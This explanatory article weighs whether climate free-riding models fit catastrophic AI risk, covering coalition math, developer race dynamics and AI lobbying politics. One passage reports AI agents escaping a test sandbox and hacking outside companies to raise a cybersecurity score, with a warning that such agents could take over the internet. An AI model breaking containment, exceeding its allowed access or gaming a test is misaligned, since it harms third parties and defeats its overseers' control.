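# Climate free-riding as a model for catastrophic AI risk, and where the model fails

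## How free-riding works in climate economics

In climate economics, free-riding means enjoying the benefit of other countries' emission cuts while leaving the cost to them. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so a country that burns less coal pays for the change itself but shares the benefit with every other country. Since the early 1990s, economists have used this mismatch to explain why governments cut emissions less than would be good for them collectively, and why climate treaties tend to disappoint. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply the same reasoning to the risk of a catastrophe caused by very capable AI systems. They argue that a company or government building such systems pays for its own precautions, while the whole world benefits from the added safety.

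Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives loss of control and severe misuse by people as examples, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds harm that builds up gradually. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI systems of their time. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the growth of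 AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of the other three soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

### Externalities, public goods and the prisoner's dilemma

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. Carbon emissions are the textbook example of a harmful externality, while emission cuts benefit people who paid nothing for them. A stable climate is also a public good in the strict economic sense: one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it (Rosenberg, 2024, *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?*). Economists call a public good global when it benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it. The ozone layer is another example.

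Since nobody can exclude a country that contributes nothing from the benefits, each country has a reason to let others contribute. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives three conditions for the many-country version: each country does better by defecting than by cooperating, however many others cooperate; every country gains when another cooperates; and all countries prefer universal cooperation to universal defection.

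### Ten countries acting alone

Suppose that n identical countries each choose an emission cut, q. Every unit cut anywhere brings every country a benefit of b. A country that cuts q pays c·q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before, as it would if a government took the cheap measures first. Writing Q for the total of all cuts, a country's payoff is

b·Q − c·q²/2.

A government that considers only its own payoff cuts emissions until the cost of the next unit, c·q, equals the benefit to its own country, b, so it stops at q = b/c. Other countries' cuts don't affect this choice, because they add the same amount to its payoff whatever it does. A planner who counted the benefit to all n countries would value the same unit at n·b and ask each country to cut n·b/c.

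With ten countries and b = c = 1, each country acting alone cuts 1 unit, for a total of 10 and a payoff of 9.5 each. At the joint optimum, each cuts 10 units, for a total of 100 and a payoff of 50 each. But each country has an incentive to cut less. If one goes back to cutting 1 unit, the total falls only to 91, and its payoff rises to 90.5 while the other nine countries' payoffs fall to 41. All ten have this incentive, and if they all act on it, total cuts return to 10.

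The shortfall grows with the number of countries. When n countries each act alone, they achieve 1/n of what they should, or 0.5 percent for 200 countries.

### Why no treaty holds more than three

No world government can force a country into a climate treaty, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what a treaty could achieve without outside enforcement. A treaty is self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The usual way to find such a treaty is with a two-stage model, which Harstad (2024) works through in *On International Cooperation*. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the emissions cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own.

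A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all k of them, so each member cuts k·b/c. Outsiders go on cutting b/c. Now let one member leave. Its own cut drops from k·b/c to b/c, and the k − 1 members who remain, no longer counting its benefit, each trim theirs by b/c. Total cuts fall by 2(k − 1)·b/c. Measured in units of b²/c, the leaver loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. Staying is worthwhile only if the saving is no larger than the loss:

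(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1), or k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side of the last inequality factors into (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only for k from 1 to 3. The numbers for the ten-country example are as follows.

| Members | Total cuts | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

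The third member is indifferent between staying and leaving, and a fourth would rather leave. A self-enforcing treaty can therefore achieve at most 16 units of cuts out of a possible 100. The seven outsiders do better than the three members, netting 15.5 each against 11.5. With 200 countries, the same treaty raises total cuts from 200 to 206, when the optimum is 40,000. This fits Barrett's conclusion that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than they would by acting alone.

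In this model, the number of countries that join the coalition does not depend on b or c. Even a worse climate threat, represented by a higher b, does not attract more members, because each member then cuts more and the cost of membership rises in step with its benefit. The total number of countries does affect how close the coalition comes to the optimum, and in a world of only three emitters, a coalition of three would include everyone and reach it.

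The model assumes that members keep their word. Barrett argues in the 1998 paper that this makes it only slightly less realistic, because the worst a cheating member can do is what it would do as an outsider, so a threat strong enough to keep it in the treaty will also stop it from cheating. Harstad thinks compliance may well be the harder problem, since the others keep cutting emissions as promised until they notice the cheating. In the ten-country example, a country that openly leaves the full coalition gets 81.5, because the remaining nine reduce their cuts, while one that stays in and cheats gets 90.5 until the others find out.

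### Which results survive other assumptions

Actual environmental treaties usually have far more than three members. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, give an average membership of 25 countries and report that more than three quarters of treaties have more than five members. Economists call this the paradox of international agreements. One explanation is that big treaties require little of their members. In Barrett's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each country either cooperates or does not, fewer countries can sustain full cooperation as the total gains from it grow, and all 200 or so can sustain it only when those gains are small. The other explanation is that the assumptions behind the three-member result are too strict. It assumes identical countries that decide once, with no penalties for outsiders and no side payments.

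Countries that meet year after year can threaten to end all cooperation after one defection. In the example, full cooperation is worth 40.5 a year more to each country than acting alone. A defector gets 81 more than it would by acting alone, but only for one year, so cooperation is worthwhile for any country that gives next year at least half the weight of this one. Harstad derives the same threshold in general form. Barrett objects that nobody would carry out the threat. The other countries would have to give up their own gains to punish one defector, and the more of them there are, the more they would lose and the more they would want to renegotiate. Having many periods does not help by itself either. Harstad finds that if a treaty can fix everything its members do, including their investment in clean technology, the limit stays at three members however patient the countries are, because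 patience raises the value of both joining and staying out.

A less complete climate treaty, one that fixes emissions but leaves investment to each government, may have more members. If a member leaves, the rest prefer a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Under a short agreement, countries don't want to invest much in clean technology, because those that have more of it will have to accept deeper cuts in the next round of talks. The drop in investment hurts every country, including the one that left, which makes leaving less attractive. At some technology costs, every country joins. But the effect depends on the order of events. In a later model by Eichner and Kollenbach, described in Harstad's 2024 survey, the timing removes the investment problem and the coalition shrinks again.

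Larger groups can also hold together if countries look ahead. In the basic model, a country that leaves expects the others to stay. If it expects further departures, a group of five can hold, because after one country left, another would follow and the group would end at three. The first country to leave would then get 15.5 as an outsider, less than the 17.5 it gets as one of five. By the same reasoning, a group of eight can hold, and in the ten-country example it would bring total cuts to 66.

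Penalties for leaving directly reduce the incentive to free-ride. To keep all ten countries in the agreement, the penalty would have to exceed 31.5, the difference between a country's payoff from leaving (81.5) and from staying (50). The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it. According to Barrett, this deters free-riding, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate lacked such a deterrent. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a similar approach for climate, a club whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders do not get. *Earth stewardship* describes this as a way to overcome free-riding. Members must still find it worthwhile to impose the penalty.

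Differences between countries usually make the coalition smaller, according to Harstad's survey. Side payments can persuade reluctant countries to join, and when countries differ a great deal, a large coalition may be impossible without such payments. Some countries may even want warming. Rosenberg expects it to give Russia more farmland and easier access to its Arctic coast, which would mean a negative b in the model. He also doubts that a country is the right unit, since he thinks firms and political elites make the choices that the model attributes to nations.

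Members can also ask less of each other. Harstad shows that if each member gives the others' benefits a fraction w of the weight it gives its own, a coalition holds as long as it has no more than 1 + 2/w members. At w = 1 the limit is again three. At w = 2/9 all ten countries join and each cuts 3 units, for a total of 30, nearly twice what the ambitious treaty of three achieves. The Paris Agreement differs from Kyoto in roughly this way, with more members and weaker commitments from each.

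The number three depends on the particular shape of the benefit and cost curves, as Harstad himself notes. The gap between 10 and 100 is more robust, because it requires only that most of the benefit from a country's cuts goes abroad and that b stays constant. If damage instead rises faster and faster with emissions, countries outside the treaty may respond to it by emitting more, which economists call leakage. And if there is a threshold beyond which every country collapses together, *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) shows that the countries that reach it have enough reason of their own to stop. A treaty would then be needed at most to coordinate them.

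### The proposed AI counterparts

Writers who apply the model to AI replace the emitter with the frontier developer, or the government that oversees it, and replace abatement with slower development or more work on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals, so each firm bears the cost of its own restraint, as an emitter does. The resulting safety would be a global public good, a term that AI scientists adopted in a statement from a meeting in Venice, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether the label fits, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. As a counterpart to the climate treaty, *An International Agreement* proposes coordination among all relevant companies and governments, on the ground that developers who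 fear catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms compete, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how far the more capable of their systems has got ahead of safety. The trailing firm adds nothing to that risk, whereas in the climate model every tonne of emissions adds to the damage. What a firm loses by slowing down also depends on whether its rival slows too, while in the climate model that loss is fixed. When the risk is high enough, the firms can settle into a safe pace without a treaty, but when it is low, they race.

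*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects that an ordinary externality falls on outsiders, while an AI catastrophe would strike all the competitors as well. This objection is weaker than it sounds against the climate model, because the ten countries also suffer from their own emissions, which is why each cuts 1 unit on its own. They free-ride because nine tenths of the benefit from any further cut goes to others. A developer that counts only its own losses from a disaster is in a similar position.

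| Element of the model | Proposed AI counterpart | Is the pairing disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Emitter: a country | A frontier developer, or the state that oversees it | Yes. For Fudenberg and Koh only the leader's capability creates risk |
| Abatement: an emission cut, at a cost set by its size | Slower development or more safety work | In part. Restraint has a cost, but it may depend on what rivals do |
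| Damage: warming that grows with total emissions | A catastrophe caused by AI | Yes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* finds the two risks alike only "in some narrow ways", chiefly that the harm may be irreversible |
| Treaty: an agreement on cuts | An international agreement to halt or limit development | In part. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) expects that faster change and more varied actors may call for new institutions |

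## The view that AI risk is a free-riding problem like climate change

Supporters of the climate analogy do not claim that AI resembles the climate in every way. Their argument has four steps:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm people far outside the company and country that built the system.
2. A developer that takes precautions, or a government that requires them, pays for them in money, time and lost ground to rivals.
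3. The added safety protects everyone, including rivals that took no precautions.
4. Each developer and government therefore takes fewer precautions than all of them together would want.

The last step follows for AI as it does for emissions, because each actor weighs the whole cost of a precaution against only its own share of the benefit.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first step on a small scale. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire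 internet.

### Who makes the argument

In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik responds to an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He objects that nothing could enforce such a pause. Companies that kept going would get ahead and later benefit from the safer AI that the others' caution had produced. Countries have the same incentive. If the United States regulated AI research, for example, China and Japan could continue theirs. Juvshik calls climate change "a particularly close parallel" because greenhouse gases and the dangers of AI both cross borders. He points out that the United Nations cannot enforce the Paris Agreement, and he wants AI rules backed by heavy fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges.

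Juvshik also calls AI itself a public good, like a subway. Strictly speaking, neither is one, because turnstiles and subscriptions can keep out people who don't pay. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) explains that individual and group interests are usually easy to align when suppliers can exclude non-payers and one person's use leaves no less for others. The free-riding argument is stronger for protection from catastrophe, which no developer can sell to some people and withhold from others.

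In *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (Just Security, 2023), Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, gives three reasons why AI governance is weak. One is the world's failure to solve collective action problems, with climate change as the prime example. The others are the shift of power from public institutions to companies, which released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models in Stanford's count for 2022, and most governments' fear that strict rules would drive innovation abroad. The tragedy, in his view, is that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest have the least power. This differs from the basic climate model, in which every country has the same power and the same reason to act. A small country with no frontier developer is not free-riding when it does nothing, because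 it has no frontier development to restrain.

In his later essay *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) uses climate more as a warning than as a model. Action on climate remains difficult even though warming is slow and scientists largely agree about it, whereas AI moves fast and there is no consensus. He adds that a few private firms decide what to build, how quickly to build it and when to release it, so an agreement among governments would have to reach those firms.

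Blomquist and colleagues give the version closest to textbook economics. Companies pay the full cost of safety measures but receive only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety, as they have supplied too little climate protection and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, too few vaccines for poorer countries. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few developers and governments that could act now will feel less pressure to do so.

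By 2026, people inside the leading companies were making part of this argument. In July, more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. The company argues that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

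New York legislators want the labs to solve the problem among themselves, at least for now. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to negotiate a joint limit on how fast they develop AI, which outsiders could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Juvshik would expect such an agreement to fail without penalties.

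The companies' statements mainly support the second step, that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. They fear that rivals would overtake them, but this doesn't imply that rivals would benefit from the safety their precautions provide. Whether rivals would benefit depends on the kind of precaution.

### Safety knowledge and restraint

Juvshik's claim that companies could free-ride on others' pauses combines two different goods: safety knowledge, such as a technique for inspecting what happens inside a model, which others can use for free, and restraint in building or releasing AI, which others can exploit. A pause makes anyone else's AI system safer only if the pausing company uses the time for safety research and shares the results.

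Free-riding on knowledge means using it without helping to pay for it. This doesn't harm the knowledge, but it weakens the incentive to produce any. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point about inventions in 1962, and *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies it to AI safety. The paper proposes requiring developers to release small models derived from their large ones, so that outside researchers can develop safety methods that carry over to the large models.

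Once a safety technique exists, it does more good the more companies adopt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was founded partly on this reasoning, with the idea that it would publish safety techniques and others could adopt them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by scientists from several countries, holds that even competitors gain from collaborating on some safety research.

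Free-riding on restraint does more damage. If one company pauses, a competitor that keeps building can take its customers and its lead, and may build the system the first company held back.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a safety technique costs 6 to produce and is worth 4 to each of four developers. None would pay for it alone, but they can split the bill at 1.5 each. If one refuses, the other three can pay 2 each and still gain 2 each. Suppose instead that a pause by any one developer lowers the risk for all four, which is worth 4 to each. The developer that pauses loses 6 in sales, and its three rivals pick up 2 each. Pausing alone leaves a developer 2 worse off, just as paying for the technique alone would. If all four pause, their sales don't change and each gains 16 from the lower risk.

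| | Gain to each if all four contribute | Gain to one that refuses | Gain to each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technique | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pause | 16 | 18 | 10 |

If one developer free-rides on the technique, each of the others loses 0.5. If one free-rides on the pause, each of the others loses 6, of which 4 is protection and 2 is sales. A few willing developers or a government grant can therefore provide the technique, but a pause requires nearly all developers to take part and some way of checking that they comply.

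The example assumes that every pause lowers the risk by the same amount. If the danger comes mainly from whoever keeps building, the three that pause may lose sales and get no protection. In that case, the fourth is not free-riding in the economist's sense, because the pauses produce no shared benefit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a related distinction between races, in which competition directly undermines safety, and failures to cooperate, which include free-riding on others' safety investments.

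In practice the two goods overlap. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can share monitoring tools, test procedures and shutdown mechanisms without helping rivals build stronger systems. Sharing is harder with research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or with work that makes systems more reliable, because both can also make systems more capable. A company that shares such work may fall behind its rivals, much as it would by slowing down. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that companies may do less safety research if they have to share what they discover.

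Restraint may be valuable mainly because it gives researchers time to learn. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

### Do developers and governments fit the argument?

The argument applies only to an actor that sees the risk, bears a small part of the harm and loses by being careful.

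A free-rider would welcome a binding agreement that covered all its rivals. An actor that considers the danger negligible would see little point in a treaty even if everyone else signed, so it is not free-riding when it keeps developing AI. The July signatories asked for an international way of slowing down, so by this test they look like would-be cooperators stuck in a free-riding problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that month that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported. In 2023 Juvshik had little more evidence than Altman's remark that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of what it was building.

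The evidence on governments is weaker. Chatham House, a British research institute, says the US administration is trying to shield the industry from hard regulation and that competition between the United States and China has stalled global talks. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline does not limit what either country builds. Chesterman observes that technology companies accept regulation in principle but oppose specific proposals. They may not take the risk seriously, but a company that did might also oppose a law that bound it and not its foreign rivals.

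Supporters of the analogy mostly assume that an actor bears only a small part of the harm it causes. This is plausible for many ordinary harms because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to prevent damage that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A sudden catastrophe is different because it could destroy the company that caused it.

Even that prospect may not make a company careful enough if it cares only about profit, as in the model by Fudenberg and Koh. Two evenly matched firms whose systems are just within the limits of what is safe can race at top speed, or advance only as fast as safety does. Racing makes their profits grow faster by

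(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Both firms earn more by racing unless the risk of disaster is at least this high. If racing together makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, they do better by racing at any constant risk below about 10% a year. People with no share in the profits would presumably want a far lower limit.

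Free-riding can also occur within the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one developer's carelessness could devastate all the others, for example by destroying public trust, so each has an incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the harm. With only a few developers, though, each bears a much larger share of such harm than a typical country does of climate damage. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might similarly have enough at stake to invest in safety whatever others did, although powers acting separately could still speed up the race.

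The premise that caution puts a company at a disadvantage has the most testimony behind it, but much of this comes from companies for which it is also an excuse. Companies do sometimes show restraint on their own. OpenAI says it paused the training of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position, and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. This is compatible with free-riding, which predicts too little restraint rather than none. Amodei also reports that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that rivals then take an interest in them. However, in January 2026 he had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that commercial benefits would not be enough and that only legislation would solve the problem. Lockwood quotes the passage on his website.

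The disadvantage of being cautious also depends on the rules. Drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market first, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that they rarely compete by cutting back on safety, because regulators can reject a drug, courts can award damages, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. This supports Juvshik's case for enforceable regulation.

A slowdown that everyone joins might do the leading company no harm. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Chesterman suspected in 2023 that the largest companies were calling for regulation at least partly in the hope of strengthening their position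 and raising their competitors' costs.

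## The view that the real obstacle is conflict over who wins and loses

Chesterman's suspicion treats AI regulation as a contest over who profits from it, and some political scientists explain climate policy in a similar way. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that distributive conflict can explain the pattern of climate policy without any free-riding between countries. Distributive conflict is a struggle over a policy between groups that would gain from it and groups that would lose. On this view, a government acts on climate when the expected winners at home are stronger than the expected losers.

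### Do governments wait for each other?

Aklin and Mildenberger derive two predictions from the free-riding view, that governments will match each other's efforts and that they will do little until a treaty restrains free-riders. They compared these predictions with quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found weak support for both. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether or not a treaty dealt with free-riding.

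Some well-known cases fit this view. Finland, Sweden and Norway introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before any global climate treaty existed. The European Union and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, a year after the United States had rejected it.

Aklin and Mildenberger also claim, more cautiously, that even where free-riding could explain what a government did, distributive conflict usually could too. A government that does nothing may be waiting for others to act, or it may have given in to its coal industry, and from outside the two look the same. They worry that climate institutions may therefore be aimed at the wrong problem.

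### Owners who could lose everything

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a conflict between two groups of asset owners. The first group owns assets that speed up warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants. The second owns assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Labor counts as an asset too, so a coal miner belongs to the first group. Climate policy reduces the value of the first group's assets, and warming reduces the value of the second's.

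Most distributive politics concerns gains and losses at the margin, such as a fall in wages. Colgan and colleagues call politics "existential" when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. An oil company in that position will fight a climate policy even if the country as a whole would gain. The five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

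Obstruction of this kind differs from free-riding because a free-rider wants other countries to cut their emissions. Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the United Nations climate panel's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Colgan and colleagues argue that it was trying to block cuts by any country, since any cut would reduce the value of its oil.

In their theory, the balance of power changes over time. Owners whose assets lose value also lose the means to oppose policy, so a policy passed now can weaken its opponents later. Governments can also sometimes buy off opponents. Britain compensated slave-owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and a civil war followed.

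### Conditional pledges in ten countries

A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only if others do something comparable. It is an obvious remedy for free-riding because a country that makes one does not risk bearing the cost alone. It might also appeal to voters. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2021) give two reasons why people may accept costly policies more readily when other countries act: the policies are more likely to work, and many people think it fair to reciprocate.

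Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested how the public reacts to such pledges, using three experiments in ten major emitting countries. They found that:

- a government's pledge raised support for ambitious climate policy in other countries only if it was unconditional;
- countries that asked for money or technical help won foreign support for it only when they combined the conditional pledge with an ambitious unconditional one;
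- in most countries, people favored attaching conditions to part of their own country's pledge only if its unconditional part was already at or above the average effort needed to prevent dangerous warming.

Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges do more to build support at home than to obtain better agreements abroad. This counts against the free-riding view, at least as an account of public opinion. But the first result also counts against a purely domestic explanation, because people did respond to firm promises from other countries. The experiments also measured public support, and governments answer to industries as well as voters.

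### The objection from collective-action models

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, object that standard models of free-riding make neither of the two predictions, so testing those predictions does not test the models. The ten-country example supports their objection. Each country cuts 1 unit whatever the others do, so it neither matches their efforts nor waits for a treaty. The only sign of free-riding is that each country cuts 1 unit instead of 10.

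In a common variant of the model, countries do respond to others' efforts, but by cutting less when others cut more. Suppose each country's benefit from a further unit of cuts starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with every unit cut anywhere. Ten countries acting alone again cut 1 unit each. If nine of them double their cuts, the tenth does best to cut only about 0.18. Countries match each other's cuts mainly in versions where they meet repeatedly and punish defectors. If governments don't match each other, this suggests that no such system of threats is working, as Barrett would expect.

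Aklin and Mildenberger replied with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Their more cautious claim still holds despite the objection. A model that allows for no response, a negative response and some action without a treaty is hard to refute with the record of climate policy, but the record can't do much to confirm it either.

Both explanations may be true at once. Suppose lobbying leads every government in the ten-country example to count the cost of cuts twice. Total cuts are then as follows.

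| | No treaty | Treaty that all ten join |
|---|---|---|
| Governments count costs once | 10 | 100 |
| Governments count costs twice | 5 | 50 |

If cuts start at 5, removing the lobby's influence doubles them to 10, while a full treaty multiplies them by ten, to 50. Domestic conflict would be the larger obstacle only if governments counted industry's costs more than ten times over. With only two countries, counting those costs more than twice over would be enough.

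### Evidence that could tell the theories apart

One test of free-riding is how governments react when another country changes course. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) examined climate laws passed by 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024. Countries tended to pass more laws after a year in which others had passed more. After Joe Biden won the US presidency in 2020, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. There was no clear change after Donald Trump's victory in 2016. If countries did less when others did more, they should have passed fewer laws after Biden's victory and more after Trump's.

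Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. A country that invests in a green economy reveals that it expects the investment to pay off, which encourages others to invest. In his model, countries are still tempted to free-ride, but learning can outweigh that temptation.

These results count against the variant in which one country's cuts replace another's. They don't show that countries make enough effort, and Melnick separates the question of how countries respond to each other from whether they all do too little. The results also don't favor a purely domestic explanation, which gives no obvious reason for an American election to affect laws elsewhere. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* also argues that political networks between countries support conditional cooperation on climate targets. Melnick treats his correlations between countries' policies as a check on the models'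 assumptions rather than proof of cause and effect. His estimate for the 2020 election uses about four years of data on either side, a period that includes the pandemic, although it holds up when he allows for each country's own trend. The number of laws is also a poor measure of how much they cost.

A large country keeps more of the benefit of its own emissions cuts, so if free-riding matters, small countries should do less in proportion to their size. *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* finds such "cheap riding" in the pledges that countries made before the 2015 Paris conference. If distributive conflict alone explained countries' efforts, those efforts would depend on the strength of each country's fossil-fuel industry, and size would not matter in itself.

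The most direct evidence for distributive conflict would be a country that adopted costly measures after power shifted at home but nothing changed abroad. Such cases are hard to isolate. In *The Political Economy of The Clean Energy Transition*, Gazmararian and Tingley (2025) note that existing research focuses on industrialized democracies and often treats free-riding and distributive conflict as competing explanations. They argue that domestic institutions, state capacity and international constraints shape the outcome together.

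### Who gains and who loses from fast AI development

Investors in AI companies and employees who own shares gain most directly from fast development. Chip and electricity suppliers and construction workers also gain. The costs are spread more widely. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that AI is pushing up the price of memory chips and adding to demand for electricity and construction labor. In a survey it cites, 81% of economists expected AI to add to inflation in the coming year. People whose jobs AI could replace have more to lose, and people who live near data centers have complaints too. The article describes data centers as a difficult political target because unions defend them and their effects are local.

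In the United States these groups fight partly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes three networks:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.
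- Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.
- Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together object mainly to who controls AI, and want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it. Their backers include AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

By Gage's count, the first network spent $27.9 million on elections in 2026, and the other two, which wanted more rules, spent a combined $44.4 million. AI industry money therefore went to both sides, whereas in the usual picture of climate politics, fossil-fuel companies fund the opposition to regulation. Anthropic may be acting on its fear of catastrophe, or it may expect to do well under strict rules. The Leading the Future camp says that regulation entrenches established companies, which would make the dispute a distributive conflict within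 the industry.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By late October, the AI groups were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

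In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists. In the largest, it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The third network opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

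It is hard to say how much the money mattered. The Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of their wave and the spending are difficult to separate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. But in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The elections do show that a well-funded industry group can lose when the public dislikes its cause. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

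Hashim expects Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups and to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Congress's response would give some evidence on the two theories, because the balance of power has shifted in Washington without any agreement that binds China. If Congress imposes costly limits anyway, domestic conflict would look like the better explanation of its earlier inaction. Rules that cost little would prove little, since a country acting alone would do something under either theory. It also wouldn't settle the matter if Congress held back and blamed China, because opponents of regulation already argue that rules help China.

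Evidence from outside the United States is more limited. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models in the European Union's AI Act and proposed self-regulation instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, as Germany did in Aleph Alpha. Their governments may have been protecting future winners at home, but they may also have feared falling further behind the United States. In China, companies can't fund rival parties in competitive elections, so a similar conflict would take place within the Communist Party and the ministries, where outsiders would see little of it.

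### Does this view fit AI better than climate?

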